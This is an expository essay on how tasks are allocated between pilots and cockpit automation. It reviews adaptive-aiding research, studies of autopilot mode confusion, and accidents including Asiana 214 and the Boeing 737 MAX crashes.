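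The two approaches can also be combined. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a program that reassigns tasks according to both how well they are going and physiological signs of the analyst's workload. Its developers tested the decision rules in computer simulations, so they could try many more situations than they could have with human participants. Simulations like these, and Rouse's in the 1970s, can help designers choose a rule, but designers cannot use them to establish how people will behave once a computer starts taking tasks from them.

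## When pilot and computer do not know who is doing what

Rouse's design lets either the pilot or the computer do any waiting task, so help is available wherever it is needed, but no task is permanently assigned to either. Enstrom and Rouse (1977), in *Real-Time Determination of How a Human Has Allocated His Attention*, warned that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Bainbridge added that without this knowledge, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. A pilot who lacks this information has to find it out, guess, or do the task anyway, and each takes up time that the computer was supposed to save.

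### When both act, or neither does

Suppose a fuel fault and a hydraulic fault are waiting, and each takes six seconds to fix. If the pilot takes one and the computer takes the other, they finish both in six seconds. If they both start on the fuel fault, the hydraulic fault isn't fixed until 12 seconds have passed, the same as if the pilot had been working alone.

The pilot and the computer can also undo each other's repairs. A pilot may press a button to start a backup pump just after the computer has started it. If the same button also stops the pump, the pilot turns it off by mistake. The pressure stays low, and the pilot has to work out whether the pump has failed, the gauge is wrong or the computer has intervened. Chu and Rouse expected competition for the same task or equipment to cause confusion, raise workload and worsen performance. They designed their simulator to prevent such competition,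 so their experiment does not show how often it would otherwise have happened.

The opposite problem is that nobody does a task because the pilot believes the automation is doing it. Chou and Funk (1990), in *Management of Multiple Tasks*, discuss a Lockheed L-1011 that crashed near Miami in 1972, killing about 100 people. The whole crew was trying to diagnose a faulty landing-gear light. Investigators concluded that the crew had accidentally disengaged the autopilot and that the aircraft had started a slow descent, which nobody noticed. Chou and Funk attribute this to the crew not paying enough attention to the altimeter. But checking an altimeter takes very little time, and the crew neglected it at least partly because they thought the autopilot was holding the altitude.

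Chou and Funk also counted errors in task management in 14 US accident reports. Of the 28 errors they found, 11 were in starting a task, which included starting it too early, too late or not at all. Another six were in ending a task and five in monitoring one. These figures do not measure how common such errors are, because Chou and Funk picked accidents that involved them. The figures also do not separate tasks that pilots left to the automation from tasks that nobody thought of. Chou and Funk first explained the errors in starting tasks by pilots' limited knowledge of the aircraft or its procedures in abnormal conditions, which a clearer division of tasks would not fix.

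### When the pilot redoes the computer's work

Pilots may do a task themselves even when they know it is assigned to the computer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pilot needs 10 seconds to make a decision and 3 seconds to check one the computer has made. If the computer is right nine times out of ten, and the pilot decides afresh only when it is wrong, the average is 4 seconds. A pilot who always makes the decision first and then compares it with the computer's needs 13 seconds, however accurate the computer is.

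According to Bainbridge, Ephrath described a case like this in 1980, a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Her source was a talk at a NATO symposium in Denmark, and she does not describe the task, the participants or the size of the effect. The explanation makes sense, but this is weak evidence that people commonly behave this way.

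Chu and Rouse could not test this explanation because their computer made no errors. In 1976, Rouse and colleagues had planned to study whether pilots could tell when a computer aid started to perform worse. That study would have come closer to the problem Ephrath raised, because a pilot who cannot easily tell good help from bad has to check all of it or risk accepting mistakes.

Bainbridge thought that a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the computer's steps back to the point of disagreement. Such methods may be less efficient technically, so designers might have to slow the computer somewhat to make its decisions quick to check.

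### When the pilot takes over at the worst moment

People often have to take over from automation because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that they then need to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but are likely to be out of practice. In her example, an industrial plant operator who takes manual control after a long period of monitoring may overcorrect and make the plant swing back and forth around its target. It is then hard to tell whether an abnormal reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

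The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for its behavior. A pilot may have only seconds. Ephrath and Young had commented that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time even when the person chooses when to switch.

A delay in taking over can also make the pilot's job harder. When the autopilot failed in Chu and Rouse's simulator, a student who took over after two seconds had a two-degree error to correct, while one who took ten seconds had a ten-degree error and was also farther off the route.

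In the 1985 China Airlines accident, the autopilot masked the effects of an engine failure, and the crew put off taking over while they tried to restart the engine. Chou and Funk note that the captain told the flight engineer to restart it at about 40,000 feet, well above the maximum altitude for a restart. Both the operating manual and the captain's training recommended flying by hand in this situation, but the captain left the autopilot on.

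People also take over by choice, and they may do so more often when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 article by H. Wallace Sinaiko, *Human Intervention and Full Automation in Control Systems*. Sinaiko wrote that the operator seemed willing to let the computer handle most assignments when there was little to do, but "when loads were heavy, the men much more often stepped in" and overrode it.

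The setting was probably Cornfield, an air defense simulation at the University of Illinois, although Bainbridge does not name it. *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System* (Sinaiko and Shpiner, 1960) describes how the computer judged which incoming aircraft were the most threatening, assigned interceptors to them and steered the interceptors toward them, to keep attackers out of a circular area 20 miles across. A 1958 experiment had varied how much people could intervene, and pairing interceptors with targets fits Sinaiko's phrase "assignment responsibility."

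Sinaiko and Shpiner's own experiments were fully automatic, but they suggest why operators might have intervened. With three interceptors, the computer shot down 68 percent of the targets when there were 22 and 57 percent when there were 37. With six interceptors, the share fell from 91 to 85 percent. Operators may therefore have overridden the computer more under heavy loads because they could see it letting more targets through. If so, this seems to have helped little, because in the 1958 experiment the system generally performed very well with or without human intervention.

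They may also have stepped in more often because the computer made more decisions. With five interceptors, it made about 29 assignments in a run with 22 targets and 68 in a run with 37. An operator who overrode one assignment in ten would have stepped in about three times in the first run and seven in the second, without becoming any less willing to rely on the computer. Sinaiko's remark, as Bainbridge quotes it, could refer to either a higher number of interventions or a higher rate.

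Bainbridge took the remark as a sign that people's perception of a computer's abilities matters. This could help explain why Chu and Rouse's students, by contrast, found the computer more useful when they were busier. Their computer followed the students' own order of priority and corrected faults that had only one right solution. Assigning an interceptor is more a matter of judgment, and an operator may believe there is a better choice. But operators who step in take work back from the computer when they have the least time for it. An aid that people override can therefore be clumsy even if it requires no input from them.

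### Four seconds to claim a task

Chu and Rouse gave the pilot overall responsibility for the aircraft and treated the computer as a backup. The pilot could override any of the computer's decisions. To prevent conflicts, the computer announced each task before starting it and gave the pilot a chance to take it first.

If the navigation system needed attention, for example, "NAV" flashed above its dial for up to four seconds. The student could take the task during that time, and the computer would then look for another. Otherwise, the computer started the task after four seconds, and a dim indicator on the dial showed that it was working there.

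A student working through a checklist for another subsystem could not see the dials, so Chu and Rouse added a status line in the lower right corner of the screen. It read "AIDING NAV," which flashed while the student could still claim the task and stayed on afterward. When the line was blank, the computer was not working on any subsystem. The student could tell at a glance whether a fault still needed attention, which helps prevent both neglected and duplicated tasks.

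This arrangement requires little work from the pilot, who does not have to reply. The main drawback is delay. If the computer needs six seconds to correct a fault, the announcement increases the total to ten. A shorter announcement would reduce the delay but give a busy pilot less chance to notice it.

Because the pilot does not have to reply, the computer cannot tell whether the pilot agrees or has not seen the message. This did no harm in the experiment, since the computer always did the task correctly. In an aircraft, a pilot who missed the message might later find that a valve had moved and not know why. Requiring the pilot to confirm each task would prevent this, but would add work whenever the computer tried to help.

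Chu and Rouse did not test the computer without the announcements or the status line, so it is unclear how much these contributed to the shorter waiting times or to the students' favorable ratings. The students may have liked the computer mainly because it was fast and reliable.

### Detecting where the pilot's attention is

The pilot learned from the announcements what the computer was doing, but the computer also needed information about the pilot. In Chu and Rouse's experiment, the computer took an open checklist as a sign that the student was working on a subsystem, and an off-center stick as a sign that the student was steering. This worked because nearly every task in the simulator involved a visible action. However, the computer could not detect when a student with a hand on the stick had started looking at something else.

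Kenneth Enstrom and Rouse, who had both worked earlier on the Air Force project that Chien and colleagues described, had tried to detect such shifts of attention. Their method relied on the fact that people who are paying attention to steering respond to errors in a fairly regular way. If the aircraft drifts left, they move the stick right, by an amount that depends on how far it has drifted. When their attention moves elsewhere, the response becomes weaker or less regular.

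The method has two steps. The first, system identification, uses measurements to estimate how the person moves the stick in response to the error on the display. The estimate has a "fading memory," so recent measurements count more than older ones. The second step, linear discriminant analysis, classifies the person as controlling or monitoring by comparing a weighted sum of the estimates with a cutoff.

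A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why the length of the memory matters. Suppose a pilot who is steering moves the stick 0.8 degrees for every degree of error. When the pilot starts reading another instrument, the stick movement drops to 0.2 degrees per degree of error. The cutoff is halfway, at 0.5. The computer takes two measurements a second and keeps a weighted average in which each measurement counts 90 percent as much as the one after it. The average then takes seven measurements, or 3.5 seconds, to fall below the cutoff.

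If each measurement counts only 70 percent as much as the next, the average falls below the cutoff after two measurements, or one second. But the average then depends on so few measurements that one unusual movement could make the computer falsely detect that the pilot has stopped steering. The longer memory makes such errors less likely, but a pilot who looks away for three seconds may have returned to steering before the computer detects any change.

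Enstrom and Rouse reported that experiments validated the method's usefulness, and they discussed how it could help a computer decide when to step in. Their abstract gives no accuracy rate, so it is unclear from the abstract how often the computer would have misjudged where a person's attention was. Bainbridge cited the work to raise a more practical problem, that the computer has to do these calculations in real time. This was a serious limitation in 1983, and she remarked that helping people with their limited capacity had pushed computers to the limits of their own capacity. She expected technology to catch up, as it has.

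However, faster computers do not remove the limits of the measurements. A weaker response to steering errors may indicate that a pilot has stopped attending to the steering, but it does not show whether the pilot is diagnosing a fuel fault, listening to the air traffic controller, looking out of the window or doing something else. To avoid duplicating the pilot's work, the computer needs information about which task the pilot will do next.

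### Asking the pilot or predicting the next task

The simplest way to find out what a pilot will do next is to have the pilot report it. The alternative is to predict it from a model of how people choose between tasks. Joel Greenstein, another member of Rouse's group, worked on such a model in the 1970s. In *A Model of Human Event Detection in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations*, Greenstein and Rouse assumed that people who watch several processes estimate how likely it is that something has happened in each one, and divide their attention according to these estimates.

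Revesman's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (1983), developed this approach and tested it in a simulated sheet-metal plant, where people monitored machines for failures. The model first used discriminant analysis, as Greenstein and Rouse had done, to estimate the probability that the person had detected a failure in each machine. It then used dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions, to calculate what the person should do next. The computer treated this as the person's next action and chose a different task.

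Suppose two machines, A and B, have failed. The model estimates a 0.9 probability that the person has noticed A's failure and a 0.3 probability for B's. Each second of delay loses 2 points for A and 5 for B. A simplified version of the model, which looks only one step ahead, multiplies each probability by the points lost per second, giving 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B. It therefore predicts that the person will repair A, so the computer starts on B. A computer that considered only the points lost would also start on B. But if the person had almost certainly noticed both failures, the model would predict that the person would repair B, and the computer would start on A instead.

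The first stage of the model predicted more than 80 percent of people's actions correctly, and the full model nearly 85 percent. In a further experiment, the computer worked alongside the person, and performance was significantly better when the computer used the model than when it did not. This is good evidence that a computer with an imperfect model of the person is more helpful than one with no model. But the experiment had no condition where people reported their actions to the computer, so it does not show whether reporting works better than modeling.

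A rough calculation, again with made-up numbers, suggests when prediction would take less work than reporting. If reporting a task takes the pilot two seconds, reporting ten tasks takes 20 seconds. If the tasks all arrive within two minutes, as they might on approach, reporting takes a sixth of the pilot's time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time will make 1.5 mistakes in ten tasks on average. If each mistake makes the pilot waste six seconds on a task that the computer is also doing, the pilot loses nine seconds in total, less than half the time spent reporting.

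In this example, prediction saves the pilot time as long as the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If a mistake takes up 20 seconds because the pilot has to work out what the computer did, the model would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time, so one that was right 85 percent of the time would no longer be worth using.

Besides wasting time, a wrong prediction can leave a task undone. In the plant example, if the model predicts that the person will repair A but the person goes to B, the person and the computer both work on B while nobody works on A. The second stage of the model makes this more likely when people behave unusually, because it predicts the best action rather than the most habitual one. If a pilot was neglecting the airspeed during a difficult turn, as Wiener and Curry had seen, a model that assumed sensible priorities would predict that the pilot was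 about to correct it, so the computer would not step in.

Reporting avoids these mistakes only if the pilot's reports are accurate and up to date. If a pilot reported starting on a fuel fault, then stopped to answer the controller and forgot to report the interruption, the computer would keep leaving the fault to the pilot. This is most likely when the pilot is busy, which is also when help is most valuable.

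Even a perfect model of the pilot would also not let the pilot know which tasks the computer has, as Enstrom and Rouse require. A cockpit that used one would still need something like Chu and Rouse's status line. Chu and Rouse's four-second announcement might also limit the harm from wrong predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that the pilot would take the fuel fault, the computer would announce that it was taking the hydraulic one. A pilot already starting on the hydraulic fault could carry on, and the computer would take the fuel fault instead.

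## Autopilot modes, silent changes and the accidents they contributed to

Chu and Rouse's students could see from a status line which fault the computer was working on. In an airliner, the text labels for the active modes serve a similar purpose. Pilots who know what each mode does can use the labels to work out what the automation is controlling and what is left to the crew, but they will get this division wrong if they misread a label or don't see it change.

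Sarter and Woods define a mode error as doing something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. With a simple device such as a word processor, a mode error matters only if the user acts. An autopilot can also change modes when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches a limit, so pilots can be wrong about the mode without having touched anything.

### One control, several effects

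In one glass cockpit that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, depending on the mode. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same on it as one of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but enters it in vertical speed mode starts a descent of 2,500 feet per minute, about four times as steep. A presentation by Endsley, who studies pilots' awareness of their situation, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible case of mode error. The crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, apparently instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees.

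Another A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods trace that accident partly to open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. This mode does not apply the altitude restrictions that the crew has programmed.

A pilot could enter open descent in three ways. The obvious one was to select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob had the same effect in expedite mode. And if the aircraft was already leveling off at its selected altitude, selecting a lower one was enough. Sarter and Woods think the Bangalore crew inadvertently entered open descent in this last way. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude they had selected earlier, and they probably did not realize it. Since they expected no mode change, they had little reason to check the labels. They discovered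 the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

Modes like these blur the division of tasks because they change which part of the automation controls which value. When the autopilot holds a vertical speed, the autothrottle holds the airspeed by adjusting thrust. In open descent, the autopilot holds the airspeed instead, and only the crew prevents the aircraft from descending too far below its proper path, so the pilots have more to do even though the autopilot is still on.

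### A mode change the pilot did not command

In Sarter and Woods's survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots, 28 reports were about mode changes the pilot had not commanded. The most common was a switch from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which the automation makes when an excessive rate of climb or descent takes the airspeed out of its permitted range.

In an example with made-up numbers, a 737 is climbing at 250 knots when the controller asks the crew to climb faster. The pilot sets 2,800 feet per minute and presses the vertical speed button. The autopilot raises the nose to reach that climb rate, while the autothrottle adds thrust to hold 250 knots. But at this weight and speed, the engines can sustain a climb of only 2,000 feet per minute. The aircraft achieves the other 800 by losing about 0.6 knots of speed per second.

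After 50 seconds, the aircraft has slowed to 220 knots, the lowest speed the automation permits in this example. The automation switches to level change mode, and the autopilot lowers the nose to regain speed.

The crew can follow these events through lamps on the control panel and green or white text on the flight displays (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

| Time | Event | What the automation is holding | What the crew can see |
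|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot sets 2,800 feet per minute and presses the button | Climb rate with the nose, airspeed with thrust | The button's lamp lights and the pitch label changes to vertical speed |
| 10 seconds | Thrust reaches its limit | Climb rate only | The airspeed starts to fall, but the mode labels stay the same |
| 60 seconds | Airspeed reaches 220 knots | Airspeed with the nose | One lamp goes out, another lights, and the pitch label changes |
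| 65 seconds | The nose drops | Airspeed with the nose | The aircraft climbs more slowly than the pilot asked |

The division of tasks changes twice, but the labels show only the second change. At 10 seconds, the autothrottle can no longer hold the airspeed, so the pilot has to do it, and only the speed reading shows this. When the labels change at 60 seconds, the crew may be talking to the controller, and so may first notice the new mode from the sluggish climb.

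Without this change, the aircraft would keep slowing toward a stall, so designers cannot remove all uncommanded mode changes without giving up some protection. But the pilot gets a slower climb than the controller asked for and has to find out why.

### How well pilots knew their modes

Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies (15 percent). The respondents averaged 944 hours on the aircraft. Two-thirds agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, as did 79 percent of those with less than 1,200 hours of experience. Forty-five percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

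The written reports are more informative than the ratings. In 38 of them, pilots described trouble with vertical navigation. They often could not tell what descent path the computer had calculated. One crew had leveled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the crew understood why. When they started the descent, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

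Sarter and Woods also watched 10 crews in 15 simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned routine operations, but in later sessions they had much the same difficulties as the experienced pilots in the survey. Some could describe what the autothrottle did in a normal takeoff but could not apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

The third study was an experiment with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown glass-cockpit aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and the controller. An observer introduced failures, recorded what the pilot did and asked questions in quiet moments.

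| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Change the route, set up a holding pattern or enter an altitude restriction | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle labels during takeoff | 15 missed at least one |
| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 15 could not |
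| Name the three ways to leave the approach mode | 17 could not, and 7 of them knew none |
| Say what happens if the selected vertical speed is too high in a climb | 11 could not |

The aborted takeoff shows what such gaps could lead to. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers forward. If the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they advance again toward takeoff thrust while the pilot is trying to stop the aircraft. Three of the 16 pilots realized their omission when the experimenters asked about it directly. Of the four who had included disconnecting the autothrottle, one knew it only as standard procedure.

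This result and several others in the table come from answers to questions, so they do not establish how many pilots would have failed to stop. A pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move, and two of the pilots said they would hold the levers back by hand.

The study also recorded mistakes that pilots actually made. Eight of the 20 selected the approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the control panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. On 11 occasions, pilots entered a new target but forgot to switch on the mode that would follow it. The six trainees made nine of these mistakes, which suggests that pilots make them less often as they gain experience. Experience seemed to help less with the approach mode error, since five of the eight pilots who made it were experienced.

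In another part of the flight, the glide slope signal failed at about 3,000 feet. The corresponding pointer and steering bars disappeared from the display, and the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display and Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely. About half the pilots understood the consequences, but the percentages in the paper (54, 15 and 23) fit a group of 13 rather than 20, so some pilots may not have faced the failure.

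Sarter and Woods built the scenario around known trouble spots, so the results do not indicate how often pilots make these errors on ordinary flights. The results show that pilots can handle routine work well despite serious gaps in their knowledge. Several pilots were unaware of their gaps until the experiment exposed them. Pilots learned with experience to avoid some of the difficulty. For one task soon after takeoff, 93 percent of the experienced pilots used the quicker control panel, while 83 percent of the trainees used the flight management computer.

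### What pilots, instructors and designers told NASA

In the years after they did these studies, Woods and Sarter talked with pilots, instructors, training managers and designers. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), their final report to NASA, paraphrases what they heard. It gives no counts, so we can't tell how common each view was, but the statements help explain why the gaps persisted.

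Training managers said that the systems took more time to learn than airlines had for training. Some taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest, including the hardest, on ordinary flights without an instructor. One comment was that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off."

When confronted with a breakdown between crew and automation, some designers replied that the system had performed as designed, or that it was logical and certain people just didn't understand it. Others said they had wanted to improve the design but had to keep it compatible with an earlier aircraft. Each group tended to look to another for the solution, with trainers wanting simpler systems and designers wanting better training.

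From this work and their earlier studies, Woods and Sarter concluded that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the pilot does not fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback. They also found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the mode labels. By then, the aircraft might already have flown through its assigned altitude.

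An FAA team reached similar conclusions in 1996. According to Learmount, its report gave mode confusion as the prime example of a vulnerability in the whole aviation system rather than an isolated human or machine error. Woods and Sarter were both on the team, so its report is not independent support for their findings.

### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman attributed the problems of the new cockpits to poor feedback, whereas critics often blamed too much automation. Norman argued that automation worked well in normal conditions but gave the crew little sense of what it was doing, so they were unprepared when it reached its limits. He thought the automation of the time was at an awkward intermediate level of intelligence, able to take control but unable to handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed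 as a colleague would. He recommended that designers make it either less intelligent or more so.

He supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose a captain hands control to the autopilot, and one wing slowly becomes heavier than the other. The autopilot compensates by turning the control wheel further and further, without drawing attention to it. If the captain hands control to the first officer instead, the first officer makes the same correction but will probably mention it. The captain isn't flying the aircraft in either case, so the difference is whether the captain hears about the problem.

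A crew reported a similar incident to NASA in 1987. At 35,000 feet, the flight engineer pointed out that the fuel level was dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be supplying the engines. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll, because it was losing fuel from one wing and was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The wheel's position had indicated the imbalance all along, but the pilots looked at it only after the engineer's remark. No similar remark alerted the China Airlines crew whose autopilot had compensated for a failing engine.

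Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain did not answer the first officer's warning that the approach was too low. The captain may already have been incapacitated, but rarely answered anyway, so the silence did not seem unusual. Norman used the case to show that poor communication is dangerous whether or not a machine is involved. It also weakens his thought experiment, because a human colleague cannot be relied on to speak up either. In a United Airlines simulator study that he cited, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

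Sarter and Woods's experiment supports Norman's argument on the glide slope failure. The information was in front of the pilots, but the only sign of the failure was that something had disappeared. A display that drew attention to the loss would probably have helped them. Sarter and Woods's later finding that crews notice surprises through the aircraft's movement also fits Norman's argument.

Misleading displays explain the answers to the takeoff question less well. The pilots were describing a procedure before the takeoff began, so no display could have misled them, yet most still left out the autothrottle. Better labels would not help a pilot who does not know what the labeled mode does. Sarter and Woods thought poor feedback and gaps in pilots' knowledge reinforced each other, because pilots who get little feedback have few chances to correct a wrong idea of how the system works.

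They also recommended reducing the number and complexity of modes. The 737-300 had at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots had to learn what each one did and how they interacted. This is partly an argument against too much automation. Norman also accepted that removing some existing automation could be an improvement, but his subtitle draws too sharp a contrast between poor feedback and "overautomation".

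More feedback is not always better. Norman criticized alarms that go off whenever a single reading crosses a threshold, and Woods and Sarter warned against alerts that distract a crew from more serious problems. A mode that fails to change may be the hardest problem for a crew to notice, because its label stays the same. Barshi thinks that Korean Air Lines flight 007, which the Soviet Union shot down in 1983, probably strayed off course partly because its autopilot stayed in heading mode when the pilots expected it to follow their programmed route. He therefore wants automation to indicate when the conditions for an expected change are missing.

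### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall during a visual approach to San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying was an A320 captain training on the 777, with 33 hours in it. The pilot monitoring had 3,200 hours on the 777 but had only recently qualified as an instructor. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, which reports on the NTSB's meeting about the accident, the aircraft was too high, and a descent of 1,500 feet per minute brought it back to the correct path. About six miles from the runway, the crew reduced the descent rate to 1,000 feet per minute.

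*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) quotes the NTSB's account of what followed. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected the "flight level change speed" mode. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose.

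None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot flying had left the airspeed to the autothrottle, which had not failed but was no longer controlling it. Nobody was controlling the airspeed, just as nobody had been controlling the altitude of the L-1011 near Miami in 1972.

The approach briefly looked normal by the usual signs, which the Flight Safety Foundation calls deceptive because the engines were at idle and the airspeed was falling rapidly. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

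Investigators did establish a failure of task allocation. The NTSB included the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" in the probable cause. It also found that a mode error was more likely because the autothrottle and autopilot were complex and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described them inadequately. Other 777 operators told NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt that their pilots did not understand the autothrottle's HOLD mode well either. An NTSB investigator responded that Boeing had used the same logic in all its widebody aircraft since the 767 of the early 1980s.

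That response could mean that the logic was safe, or that pilots had been misunderstanding it for thirty years. Sarter and Woods's experiment gives some support to the second reading. Most of their pilots could not fully predict two mode labels during takeoff, and one of these was THR HOLD, the label for a similar autothrottle mode on the smaller 737-300.

But the NTSB's probable cause also included the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of the airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. Fatigue contributed as well. The descent had gone wrong before HOLD appeared, and any of the three pilots could have read the airspeed. However, an autothrottle holding the airspeed would have added thrust as the aircraft slowed, so the mode error removed a protection that might have saved the crew from their other mistakes.

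The accident is a difficult test for Norman's argument because the cockpit displayed both the word HOLD and the falling airspeed. Norman would reply, as he did about the control wheel in the fuel leak, that feedback is adequate only if people notice it. That is sensible advice for designers, but it makes his explanation hard to refute, because any signal a crew misses then counts as poor feedback. Researchers could test his explanation by giving similar crews different displays and timing how long they take to notice the same mode change.

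### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would feel and respond like the previous 737.

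MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that pilots use to trim the aircraft. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues list the other ways to move it. The pilots could turn a wheel by hand or use thumb switches that ran an electric motor. The autopilot and a function called speed trim could also run the motor.

The pilot could normally stop an unwanted movement of the trim motor by moving the control column the other way, which operated a switch under the cockpit floor. But MCAS was supposed to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore stopped the autopilot from trimming nose-down but did not stop MCAS. A pilot who did not know which one was running the motor could not predict what pulling back would do. Barshi and colleagues classify this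 as a mode error. The pilot's input had a different effect in each mode, and no label showed that MCAS was active.

#### Lion Air flight 610

The Lion Air crew's confusion began before MCAS activated. The faulty sensor was on the left side. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking for the rest of the flight. Alerts then indicated that the left and right instruments showed different altitudes and airspeeds, but not which side was correct. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. The recordings contain no evidence that they completed it.

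Raising the flaps armed MCAS, but the crew could not have known this because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. When it pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed the nose back up and had the flaps partly lowered again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps lowered, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed there. But the crew raised them again, and the transcript of the voice recording shows no discussion of it.

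MCAS activated 21 times in a row, and the captain restored the trim each time. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without having mentioned these corrections. The aircraft was correctly trimmed at that moment, so the first officer had little sign of how much correction it had needed. When MCAS pushed the nose down again, the first officer did not use the thumb switch enough to counter it, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

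The captain had in effect become the silent compensator in Norman's thought experiment. Norman expected a human pilot to mention the extra effort, but this captain may have been too overloaded to do so or not fully aware of making the corrections.

#### What the investigators blamed

The findings about task allocation were that MCAS and the captain were moving the stabilizer in opposite directions, and that the captain could not tell what was working against the trim inputs. The captain had to correct the trim repeatedly while the crew was also dealing with a stall warning, conflicting instruments and a checklist, so MCAS added to a workload that was already too high.

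Indonesia's official report on the Lion Air accident also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor before the airline installed it. The crew of the previous flight had experienced the same problem but had not recorded all of it in the maintenance log. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one bad reading could activate it. The manuals and training did not cover MCAS, and the aircraft was designed and certified using incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to malfunctions.

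It is harder to attribute both crashes to ignorance of MCAS because the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about it and had reviewed how to disable it. The procedure was to cut the power to the trim motor, which also disabled the pilots' thumb switches and left them to trim the aircraft with a hand wheel. The crew did cut the power, but at high speed the forces on the stabilizer made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

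Norman's argument about feedback explains only part of the MCAS accidents. A clear indication that MCAS was active, which Barshi and colleagues suggest, could have helped the Lion Air crew. But the cockpit was already full of warnings, and even a fully informed crew would have had to keep counteracting a function that one faulty sensor could trigger. Better feedback would not have reduced MCAS's authority over the stabilizer. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide and later required changes to both MCAS and training.

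### Accident cases and the safety record

A critic could reasonably object that these accidents are hand-picked. Crews use the same modes on millions of flights that nobody investigates, and an account based on accidents leaves out the ones that automation prevented. Norman himself noted in 1989 that accident rates had fallen as airlines introduced automation, and that people usually credited the automation for the drop. When the NTSB presented its findings on Asiana 214, its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had relied too much on automated systems, but also that "automation has made aviation safer," as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports.

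The 777's safety record supports the objection. Airlines began flying it in 1995, and despite whatever pilots misunderstood about HOLD, no passenger died in a 777 crash until Asiana 214, 18 years later.

The share of accidents involving automation can also be misleading. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an older fleet has 10 fatal accidents in 10 million flights. New automation prevents eight of these but causes one other. The fleet now has three fatal accidents, a reduction of 70 percent, but automation has contributed to a third of them. Someone who looked only at the accidents would think automation had become a serious danger.

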